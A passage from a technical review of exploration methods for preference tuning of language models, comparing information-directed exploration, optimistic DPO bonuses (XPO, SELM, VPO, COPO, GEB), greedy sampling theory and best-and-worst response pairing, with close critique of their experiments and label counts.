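The nudge also makes the comparison between the two online arms fairer, because both use it to train their policies. If the passive arm improved and then collapsed, another method could beat it just by staying stable, and the win would be wrongly credited to exploration. With the nudge, passive online training can keep improving for as long as the labels last, so exploration has to beat it by collecting better labels.

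### What the factor of ten is measured against

The tenfold saving in labels comes from comparing the information-directed arm with offline training, so it includes the gains from both online learning and exploration. Asghari and colleagues credit both with enormous gains.

The passive online arm is needed to tell how much of the tenfold saving comes from online training and how much from exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four arms but don't state the gap between the two online arms in their text. They write that every alternative did much better than offline training and that information-directed exploration improved most. So passive online training already accounts for a good part of the saving, and exploration adds a further gain that is visible on the plot but that nobody has quantified.

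Other experiments give a rough idea of how much of the tenfold saving came from exploration. SEA was two to five times as label-efficient as passive online DPO. If exploration saved as much here, online training would account for the remaining factor of two to five. SEA's figure probably overstates the effect of exploration, because its passive baseline had no reward model.

*AERO* includes the closest independent test at a similar model size, a run of SEA on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Passive online DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 40.47% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 38,400 labels. SEA reached 40.56% after 9,300, about a quarter as many. The judge was a different model from the labeller, so this is better evidence than a win rate scored by the labeller. But each method was run only once, and passive DPO had gained just one point from its last 12,800 labels, so the ratio is imprecise.

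Asghari and colleagues also give an example of a win. A multiple-choice question says that a person walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have covered 20 km more, and asks how far the person actually walked. The offline model sets up the right equations but makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options is correct. The model from the information-directed arm reasons that the extra 4 km/h took five hours to add up to 20 km, so the person walked 50 km, which is right. One example is not enough to establish how often exploration improves reasoning, and neither is the win rate, because it measures what the simulated rater prefers, not whether answers are correct.

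### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The team's 2024 study had speculated about savings of several orders of magnitude. Asghari and colleagues attach a number to the idea by fitting a curve of the same form to the offline arm and to the information-directed arm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w(n) is the win rate after n labels, and a is the number of labels at which the win rate reaches 50%, where the tuned model is no better than the one it started from. The exponent b controls how fast the win rate then climbs towards 100%. With b = 0.1, ten times as many labels reduce the share of comparisons that the tuned model loses, 1 − w(n), to 79% of what it was. With b = 0.2, they reduce it to 63%.

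To find the gain at n labels, set the two curves equal and solve for m, the number of offline labels that would give the same win rate:

m = a_offline × (n / a_explore)^(b_explore / b_offline)

The gain, m / n, grows in proportion to n raised to the power (b_explore / b_offline − 1). If the two exponents were equal, the gain would stay at ten. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it has to grow a hundredfold while the labels grow fiftyfold. That requires a power of log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, so the exploratory exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one.

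The whole projection depends on that ratio. The table keeps the gain at 20,000 labels fixed at ten and varies only the ratio.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.2 (as projected) | about 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

The offline measurements stop at about 200,000 labels. The exploratory arm matches that result with about 20,000, so measuring the gain beyond that point would require more offline labels. The projected gain at a million exploratory labels depends on extrapolating the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number at the last measurement.

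Small errors grow over that distance. Suppose offline training reached a win rate of 62.2% with 20,000 labels and 70% with 200,000, which are also invented figures. The losing share falls from 37.8% to 30%, which gives an offline exponent of 0.1, and a thousandfold gain then needs an exploratory exponent of about 0.22. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on the 62.2% would be roughly one point. The projected gain would be about 3,000 if the figure were 63.2% and about 400 if it were 61.2%. A fit to a whole curve is less sensitive to such errors than a line through two points, but the error would still be large, and Asghari and colleagues present the result as a round figure.

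The fitted curve also assumes that both arms can climb towards a win rate of 100%, which is probably impossible on this measure. Asghari and colleagues average the rater's preference probabilities, and for some prompts the untuned model already gives the best answer. If the right response to a sentiment question is "Positive." and both models write it, the tuned model scores 50% on that prompt however many labels it is trained on. If a fifth of prompts were like that, the win rate could never exceed 90%. Limits on what a nine-billion-parameter model can learn would lower the ceiling further. Once either arm nears its ceiling, the fitted curve no longer describes it, and the ratio of labels could be far larger or smaller than projected.

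The comparison is also impractical, because offline training on a billion labels would mean collecting a billion judgements of the untuned model's responses before changing the model at all. With only 200,000 prompts, that is 5,000 labels per prompt. A developer with that budget would instead retrain the policy periodically and label its new responses, which is already known to work better. A projection against the passive online arm would therefore be more useful, but it can't be inferred from the offline fit. If the two online arms had similar exponents, exploration's advantage over passive online training would stay roughly constant as labels accumulated, even as both increased their lead over offline training.

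### One simulator and one model size

As in the 2024 studies, the same simulated rater labelled the training pairs and scored the final models. Infomax may be especially good at learning such a rater's quirks, because it looks for whatever the reward model cannot yet predict about the rater. Human labels, or even a second AI judge for the final comparison, would have tested how much of the gain carries over to other raters.

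All the results come from one model size, so they don't show whether the saving would grow or shrink with larger models. Larger models might need fewer labels to learn the same preferences, which would reduce the saving from exploration, or they might generate more varied responses, which would give exploration more to choose from. Asghari and colleagues also leave choosing prompts, multi-turn conversations and AI agents to future work, so the evidence covers only single replies to prompts in whatever order the dataset supplies them.

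The result is hard for outsiders to check because the rater is a fine-tuned version of a model whose weights Google has not released, and a different rater would give different win rates. A team could repeat the design with a public reward model as the rater, which would test the method but not the published numbers. No such replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *AERO*, published in November, tests a similar kind of ensemble-guided exploration, but it cites Asghari and colleagues only in a list of earlier work and does not run their method as a baseline.

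The only independent assessment found is a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. The reviewer accepts that exploration improves label efficiency inside the simulator, but doubts that the scaling would hold with real annotators, a different mix of prompts or a stronger starting model. That seems right, but even inside the simulator, the large published saving is relative to offline training. The saving over a good passive online method is shown only as a gap between two curves on a plot.

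## Optimistic bonuses added to the DPO loss

Optimistic bonuses change the DPO loss so that training makes unfamiliar responses more likely, whereas a selection rule can only choose among responses the policy has already written. XPO (from Xie and colleagues), SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) appeared within days of each other in May 2024. COPO, which estimates how often the policy has already tried similar responses, followed in 2025.

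### The XPO loss

XPO follows nearly the same loop as online DPO. In each round the current policy writes one response to a prompt, the reference policy writes another, and a labeller picks the better one. The policy then trains on all the pairs collected so far, with this loss:

loss = α Σ log π(y₀) − Σ log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The part after the minus sign is the ordinary DPO loss. The part before it is the bonus, where y₀ is the response that the reference policy wrote and α is a small positive weight. Because training lowers the loss, the bonus pushes down the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they won or lost. Probabilities sum to one, so the policy must move that probability to other responses.

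Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy writes 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. All the labels so far compare A with B, and they split evenly. The DPO term is then lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B change by the same factor, whatever the probability of C. A policy that halves both, to 30% and 19.5%, gives C the remaining 50.5% and has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, 0.69 per pair. The bonus makes the total loss lower for this new policy, so the next round will probably produce a label on C.

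With β = 0.1, the new policy implies that the labeller will prefer C to A 61% of the time. If the labels go against C, the DPO loss rises and training lowers C's probability again. If they favour C, the policy has found a better response that passive sampling would have produced once in a hundred tries.

Researchers call this optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. When an option's value is uncertain, the learner assumes the best and tries it, and then either the option is good or the new label corrects the mistake. This principle connects to the loss through the reward that DPO attributes to every policy, β log(π/π₀) + V, where V depends only on the prompt. V is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends mostly on the highest rewards. If the reward of an ordinary response stays fixed, lowering its log-ratio raises V.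 A high V in effect implies that some response is much better than the ordinary ones.

The bonus itself does not limit how far the probabilities of ordinary responses can fall. Xie and colleagues assume a limit on the log-ratio in their theory, and in their experiments they clip it to between −500 and 500 when computing the bonus. The bonus also does not specify which responses should gain the probability that ordinary ones lose. The example had only one other response, but a language model could move probability to a better answer or to gibberish.

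This makes the bonus the opposite of the affirmative nudge, which Asghari and colleagues use to raise the probability of sampled responses and stop training from collapsing. A large exploratory bonus may therefore bring back the instability that the nudge suppresses. Xie and colleagues mention, in the 2025 version of their paper, work from the same period that reversed the sign of a similar bonus to make offline training more cautious.

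### How SELM, VPO and COPO differ

SELM and VPO start from a reward model and add a term that favours reward functions under which the best possible policy would score highly, after a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Converting this into a DPO-style loss requires some approximation, and the resulting losses are close to XPO's. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), SELM has the same bonus as XPO, the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses.

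VPO averages log(π/π₀) over responses from a fixed calibration distribution. Because π₀ never changes during training, log(π/π₀) has the same gradient as log π, so the practical difference is which responses the bonus makes less likely.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels XPO needs for general policy classes. The VPO paper proves a bound only for linear rewards, and it grows exponentially as β shrinks. The SELM paper doesn't prove one.

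COPO (count-based online preference optimization) bases its bonus on a count. The classic rule gives an option tried n times a bonus proportional to 1/√n. Exact counts are useless for long responses because a language model almost never writes the same one twice, so COPO trains a small extra network to estimate how often the policy has produced similar text.

The network is trained to predict a random coin flip, +1 or −1, for each past response. If the policy has written a kind of response only once, the network can memorise the flip, and its output has size 1. After 100 such responses, the flips mostly cancel, and the network's best prediction is their average, typically about 0.1 in size. The size of the output thus falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of similar responses, as the bonus requires. COPO's bonus therefore shrinks automatically, whereas XPO needs a schedule for α.

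### When passive sampling gets stuck

The theoretical case for a bonus rests on Proposition 2.1 in the XPO paper, which shows that passive online DPO can fail even though it always trains on fresh responses. The example has one prompt and two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½, so a labeller prefers the good one 62% of the time. The reference policy generates the good response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small.

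In each round, online DPO samples two responses. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, both are the ordinary one. The two log-ratios in the loss then cancel, and the loss is 0.69 whatever the policy does. The pair contains no information, so the policy can stay where it is, and the next round begins from the same place. Over 1/(2ε) rounds, the chance that the good response never appears is at least one in four. (The 2024 preprint put this chance at 1/e, or 37%, which is slightly too high, and the 2025 version corrects it.)

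Xie and colleagues score a policy by its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy scores about 0.5. A policy that always writes the good response scores 0.875, which is a reward of 1 minus a penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8. The proposition gives a conservative gap of at least 1/8, which holds for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

With β = 0.01, the reference policy produces the good response once in about 268,000 samples, and passive online DPO can stay stuck for about 134,000 rounds. With β = 0.05, it produces the good response 8% of the time, and the guarantee that passive online DPO can stay stuck covers only about six rounds.

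β matters because it limits how rare a response can be and still be worth adopting. When β is large, the penalty for moving to a very rare response exceeds the gain in reward, so a policy that never finds it loses nothing. When β is small, even extremely rare responses are worth finding.

The figure of six rounds also depends on the numbers used in the proof. If the good response in the same example instead has probability exp(−3/(8β)), the gap at β = 0.05 is still just over 1/8 but lasts for about 900 rounds.

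The size of the rewards matters as much as β. Repeating the argument with a reward gap of Δ gives a loss of at least Δ/4 for ½·exp(Δ/(4β)) rounds. With β = 0.1, a common setting, and a gap of 5, this is again about 134,000 rounds. A gap of 5 means that the labeller prefers the better response more than 99% of the time, so passive sampling can get stuck at ordinary settings when a clearly better answer is very rare.

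The example is very artificial. Two long responses from a language model are almost never identical, so nearly every label changes the policy a little, and what the policy learns from one response carries over to others. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough for the policy to find rare good answers.

The 2025 version adds a result that covers any reference policy. There are now K possible responses, and the one the reference policy writes least often has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. Passive online DPO can then stay at least 1/8 below the best score for K/2 rounds, where K can be as large as exp(1/(8β)). Starting from a more varied model therefore does not fully prevent the problem, because some reward function will always favor the response that model writes least often.

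XPO escapes this trap partly because the proof assumes that only two policies are available in the example, the reference policy and the best one. The bonus favours the policy that puts less probability on the reference policy's responses, which must be the best one. In general, the number of labels in XPO's guarantee grows with a coverability coefficient, which is low if a single distribution over responses can give reasonable probability to everything that any available policy might write. If the available policies included a separate one for each of the K places where the good response could be, the coefficient would be around K, and XPO's guarantee would be no better than trying all K places.

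The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β shrinks, but the theory predicts the greatest benefit from exploring when β is small.

### A proof that passive sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. Its algorithm fits a reward model to all the labels so far and finds the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. It then samples one response from this policy and one from the reference policy. The algorithm is called greedy because it uses the reward estimates without adding a bonus, though the policy still samples at random.

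They measure regret, the total gap between the best policy and the policies used in each round. Their bound on regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the bound, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks quickly. Earlier algorithms with this guarantee relied on optimism.

The proof works because the KL penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy is at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to generate any given response. The reference policy therefore generates, at least occasionally, any response that the best policy generates often, so ordinary sampling will eventually find it.

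But "eventually" can mean a very long time. The theorem gives the multiplier on the logarithm as exp(1/β), and the detailed proof gives (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1). The table compares the multiplier with the guaranteed number of stuck rounds in Proposition 2.1, which applies only when β is below about 0.087.

| β | Stuck rounds under passive online DPO | Multiplier in the greedy bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
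| 1 | Does not apply | 80 |
| 1/3 | Does not apply | 13,000 |
| 0.1 | Does not apply | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 8 × 10⁸⁹ |

The two results are compatible. The greedy algorithm can lose at most 2 per round, so its regret over 134,000 rounds can't exceed 268,000. A bound with a multiplier of 10⁸⁹ allows far more than that, so it doesn't rule out the algorithm being stuck the whole time.

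Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential multiplier is necessary. Proposition 2.1 suggests that some exponential factor is necessary. In its example, greedy sampling also draws two responses from the reference policy each round until the good one appears, so it can get stuck for just as long. Its regret would be at least ¹⁄₁₆·exp(1/(8β)), which is much smaller than the multiplier in the bound but still grows exponentially as β shrinks.

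Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible actions and rewards that were a linear function of a five-number context. They repeated each experiment five times. At β = 1, greedy sampling and the optimistic methods improved at nearly the same rate, though the optimistic methods had slightly lower total regret. The researchers ran only greedy sampling at β = 1/2 and 1/3. Proposition 2.1 doesn't predict problems for passive sampling at these settings, so the simulations don't test the case where exploration should matter.

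Neither result establishes what happens in typical language-model training. At β = 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1, Proposition 2.1 does not apply, and the greedy bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee.

### XPO's own experiment

The 2024 preprint of the XPO paper includes one experiment on a language model. Xie and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and ran three rounds of iterative DPO, with about 20,000 prompts per round and labels from an 8-billion-parameter preference model. The baseline used the same settings with α = 0. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks with AI judges, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

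| Round | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: XPO | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: XPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.46 | 73.46 |
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO was slightly behind on all three benchmarks after one round and two to three points ahead after three rounds. However, that final lead is within the variation between random seeds, which Xie and colleagues warn can be 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks. They did not repeat the experiment because of limited resources. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, XPO finished behind DPO, with 59.74 against 61.79.

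The bonus was also extremely weak. Xie and colleagues set its coefficient, α, to 0.00001 in round one, 0.000005 in round two and zero in round three. Early in training, with β = 0.1, the DPO term acts on the log-probability of each labelled response with a weight of about 0.05, 5,000 times the weight of the bonus in round one. Even for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly with 99% confidence, the DPO term's weight is about 100 times larger. In round three the two methods used the same loss, so any difference had to come from how the first two rounds had changed the policy. A small, consistent effect can add up over many steps, but with a bonus this weak, chance is a plausible explanation for the gap.

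The experiment also differed from the algorithm in the theory. Xie and colleagues argue that one response in each pair should come from the reference policy, because drawing both from the current policy can lead to poor exploration when β is small. In the experiment, they drew both from the current policy, and the bonus penalized the likelihood of both responses, including the preferred one. Sampling this way gave the policy more relevant comparisons, but the paper's main guarantee doesn't cover the setup.

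The paper also compares XPO with a public model that others had trained with the same iterative DPO pipeline, using the best and worst of eight responses as each preference pair. That model was trained on four times as many generated responses as XPO, and it scored higher on AlpacaEval (31.7) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). The paper's claim that XPO matches other DPO variants with much less data rests mainly on this comparison.

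The version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, omits the experiment and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical, though it still calls XPO highly practical. This version can therefore support the claim that passive sampling sometimes fails, but not the claim that XPO improves a real language model. The later tests by Liu and colleagues gave mixed results.

### Criticism of the earlier bonuses

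Li, Oh and Li argue that a bonus is optimistic only if it pushes hardest towards responses that earlier policies rarely sampled, and they prove that the original formula behind the SELM and VPO bonuses does not meet this condition.

With the usual KL penalty, the formula has no effect on the policy. It trains the reward model to make the best achievable score as high as possible while still fitting the labels. Adding the same number to every response's reward raises that score. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2, for example, raising them to 11 and 12 increases it by 10. The fit to the labels stays the same because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, and the best policy for the prompt doesn't change either. The reward model can therefore obtain the whole bonus without encouraging any exploration.

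The effect is worse with some other penalties. The original formula then favours responses that the reference policy already generates often, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

The criticism applies more to the original formula than to the methods people use. SELM, XPO and VPO all use approximations that make the bonus discourage familiar responses, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these versions have worked in practice. They show that all three are special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) framework.

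GEB lets the designer choose the shape of the bonus. With the KL penalty, Li and colleagues test three shapes: −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), where π is the probability of a familiar response. All three grow as π falls. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the losing response in each pair, so that it doesn't reduce the probability of winning responses.

Among familiar responses, the −π bonus pushes down hardest on those that are still likely under the policy, and the 1/π bonus on those that are already unlikely. The arctanh bonus is hardly new because, for small π, arctanh(1 − π) is almost exactly −½ log π plus a constant, which is XPO's bonus at half the weight.

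### Four bonuses under the same conditions

Li and colleagues compared GEB with DPO, SELM, XPO and VPO over three rounds of training. They started from Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label preferences. In the main test, each tuned model wrote 64 responses to each held-out prompt. The table shows how often these responses beat the starting model's responses.

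| Method | Mistral win rate | Llama win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, no bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

None of the earlier bonuses reliably beat DPO. SELM scored lower than DPO on Mistral and higher on Llama, XPO scored higher on Mistral and lower on Llama, and VPO tied with DPO on Mistral and scored lower on Llama. No difference exceeded 1.5 points.

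GEB beat DPO more consistently, by 1.2 to 2.6 points in all six comparisons. But those comparisons share only two DPO runs, one per starting model, so if both runs happened to score low, all six GEB results would look good. Another reason for caution is that XPO and the arctanh version, whose bonuses have nearly the same formula, tied on Mistral, yet the arctanh version was 2.6 points ahead on Llama. That difference may come from applying the bonus only to losing responses, from the bonus's weight, or from chance.

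Li and colleagues also tested the Llama models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO scored 25.72, and the GEB versions scored 28.27 (−π), 26.10 (1/π) and 24.90 (arctanh). The arctanh version had the best win rate of all the Llama models on the main test but the lowest of these four AlpacaEval scores. On a 500-question maths test, DPO scored 67.6, and the GEB versions scored 69.2 (−π), 68.4 (1/π) and 71.0 (arctanh). They did not report results on either test for SELM, XPO or VPO.

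There is some evidence that GEB changed what the models wrote. In the last round, the models trained with GEB sampled more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. But their text was hardly more varied by one simple measure, the share of four-token sequences that were distinct, which was 84.18% for DPO and between 84.20% and 84.48% for GEB.

The clearest gain came on hard maths problems, where good answers really are less common. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 problems, removed 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. A program labelled the solutions by checking their answers, so each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. The team measured the share of test problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

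| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

These gains of 3 to 8 points are larger than those in the chat tests, which fits the idea that exploration helps most when good answers are rare. But the training problems were much less extreme than the case in Proposition 2.1. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail twice in a row about half the time, so many of the remaining problems may have been only moderately hard. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds also favours models that vary their answers, even if their average attempt is no better. A single-attempt score would show whether GEB made the models better at maths or only more varied.

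### Tuning the bonus but not the baseline

A method with a bonus has at least one more setting than DPO, and its developers usually try several values. Reporting the best result can create an apparent gain even if the bonus does nothing. Suppose repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a team runs the baseline once and reports the best of five runs with different bonus weights, the bonus will look about 1.7 points better on average by chance alone. For comparison, XPO's lead on AlpacaEval was 2.0 points.

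For XPO, Xie and colleagues gave the baseline the same β, learning rate and number of training epochs as the bonus runs. They don't explain how they chose the schedule for α or describe a search over the baseline's settings. Shared settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a bonus could look useful just by slightly offsetting a setting that was wrong for DPO. DPO's GSM8K score fell from 77.79 after one round to 72.93 after three, which suggests it might have done better with fewer epochs or a larger β.

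GEB's developers have even more freedom in tuning, because they choose both a shape and a weight. In the maths experiment the weights for the three shapes were 50, 0.05 and 0.000005, so the largest was ten million times the smallest. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the weight based on the ratio of the bonus to the main loss, and found that performance was stable when this ratio was between 0.000001 and 0.01. That makes it less likely that GEB's gains depend on one lucky weight. But their charts vary only the bonus weight, with no matching search over DPO's β or learning rate.

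The bias can also work against exploration, as it may have when Liu and colleagues ran XPO with its original settings. Wu and colleagues, whose paper favours greedy sampling, tried only two weights for the optimistic bonus in their Bradley-Terry simulations. A better-tuned bonus might have done better in both cases.

A fair test would give every method the same number of tuning runs, choose settings on separate prompts, and retrain the chosen versions with new random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, it takes about nine seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

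## Best-and-worst response pairs as a passive baseline

A developer who has a reward model can improve on random pairs without estimating uncertainty. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the best to the worst. The public model that outscored XPO on AlpacaEval was trained on pairs of this kind. An exploratory method that draws twenty responses and picks two should have to beat best-and-worst selection from the same twenty, because otherwise its gain may come from having more candidates.

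### Sampling, scoring and repeating

The most detailed public recipe comes from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets. Then, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, they ran three rounds of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts each. A round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes n responses to each prompt, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a lower temperature makes the sampling less random).
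2. The reward model scores every response.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The pipeline drops the rest.
4. DPO trains for two epochs on the pairs from this round and all earlier ones, with β = 0.1 and the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

Dong and colleagues give n, the number of responses per prompt, as 8 where they describe the method and 16 where they describe generating the data. Three rounds therefore took either 480,000 or 960,000 responses to make 60,000 training pairs.

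Sampling more responses per prompt widens the reward gap between the best and worst, with diminishing returns. If the rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, the best and worst of eight by 2.8, and the best and worst of sixteen by 3.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the better response about 75% of the time at a gap of 1.1 and 94% of the time at a gap of 2.8.

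Eight samples per prompt explore little, since a kind of answer that the policy writes once in 100 samples turns up for only about 8% of prompts. Repeated rounds help because each one samples from a policy that already favours the previous round's winners.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical argument for taking many small steps. Rejection sampling draws exact samples from a target distribution by sampling from an easier one and discarding most of the results. Here the target is the best possible policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1 and a typical response one unit of reward below the best one, rejection sampling would keep about one response in 22,000. If it reached the same target in eleven steps, through ten intermediate policies, it would keep about 40% at each step.

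Language-model papers use the term "rejection sampling" more loosely. In Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023), it meant fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring of its own answers, with no losing response. Each version of the model learned from samples from the previous version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term in the same sense and describes the choice of prompts and reward model as poorly documented.

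Dong and colleagues call best-against-worst selection a heuristic for exploration. In their theory, the two responses should come from policies whose difference in reward is as uncertain as possible. They have no formula for that uncertainty in a neural network, so they maximise the difference in score instead, which selects different pairs. In the earlier toy case, where the reward model has learned about length but not politeness, best-against-worst selection would pair the longest response with the shortest, a comparison the model can already predict. It would never deliberately pair a polite answer with a curt one of the same length. The rule therefore belongs with the passive baselines, even though it selects its pairs.

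### How far the recipe went in 2024

Three other teams used related methods. Xiong and colleagues tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and paired the best of eight responses with an ordinary response from the current policy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used the best and worst of five responses in a baseline for their own method. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on two random responses per prompt and added a penalty on length. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds.

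| Study | Starting model | Pair used for DPO | Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Best of 8 and an ordinary response | 13B | 24.17 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Best and worst of 8 or 16 | 8B | 31.3 |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Best and worst of 5 | 0.4B | 22.30 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | OpenChat 7B | Two random responses | 34B | 50.5 |

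Random pairs produced the highest score, but the studies also used different starting models, prompts and reward models, and changing the reward model alone can shift the result substantially. Dong and colleagues' starting model scored 10.2, offline DPO raised that to 22.5, and the iterative recipe raised it to 31.3. When they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, whose scores rise more steeply with length, the same recipe reached only 20.7, less than offline DPO. Subtracting a small penalty per character from their own reward model's scores raised the result to 38.1 and shortened responses by about 40%, but the same penalty lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1.

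More rounds did not always help. The best-against-worst baseline of Wu, Sun and colleagues, trained with DPO, scored 23.81, 24.23 and 22.30 in successive rounds. Their own loss fits each response's estimated win rate separately, while DPO fits only the difference between the two responses. When they used their loss with the same way of choosing winners and losers, the score rose steadily to 28.53. The baseline may therefore have stalled because of DPO rather than its pairs.

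The length penalty of Liu, Zhou and colleagues works inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × (winner's log-ratio − loser's log-ratio) + α × (winner's length − loser's length) )

The length penalty α is 0.02 per token from the second round on. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so the log-ratios start at zero. At that point, if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, σ gives 0.88 and DPO scales the update by 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the scale is 0.88, about seven times as large. Without the penalty, the final model scored 45.5 and wrote responses nearly three times as long as GPT-4's.

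Other evaluations of the same model were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, it scored 20.7 after three rounds with the penalty, slightly below the 22.1 of ordinary DPO. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, fell from 72.0% before tuning to 65.8%. The recipe also had an advantage on AlpacaEval, because its reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings and a GPT-4 model judged the benchmark.

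The scores from 2024 are already out of date, but researchers still pair strong responses with weak ones. Asghari and colleagues (2026) train the policy on best-against-worst pairs in both online arms of their experiment. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used delta learning, a version that needs no scoring. It pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family and assumes that the large model's answer is better.

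### Counting the labels behind the scores

In best-against-worst selection, a reward model ranks the responses without new labels, but the total number of labels used depends on where that reward model comes from.

In the two 2024 studies that trained on best-against-worst pairs, by Dong and colleagues and by Wu, Sun and colleagues, the model that ranked the responses was also the labeller. A prompt with n responses therefore needs n scores, compared with two for a random pair. With n = 8, Dong and colleagues used 480,000 scores to make 60,000 pairs. This would be much more work for people, because finding both the best and the worst of eight responses by comparing two at a time can take ten comparisons, even if the person never contradicts an earlier choice. A study that counted one label per training pair would then undercount the comparisons tenfold.

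If a separate reward model does the scoring and the labeller sees only the selected pair, the new labels fall to one per prompt. The labels that trained the reward model should then count too. For example, an exploratory method might reach a given win rate with 10,000 labels collected from scratch, while best-against-worst selection reaches it with no new labels but uses a reward model trained on 40,000. The baseline would look infinitely efficient if only new labels counted, even though it used four times as many labels in total. For English chat, a developer can download a public reward model and ignore the labels that trained it. In a specialist field or a language with little preference data, someone has to pay for those 40,000 labels.

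Xiong and colleagues gave every method the same 77,000 labels, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to simulate people. The 3-billion-parameter model they tuned earned an average simulated reward of 0.27 before preference tuning and 2.15 after offline DPO. An online method that saved 52,000 of its labels for new responses reached 2.67. That method paired responses from the current policy with responses from the starting policy, so the experiment did not test best-against-worst selection.

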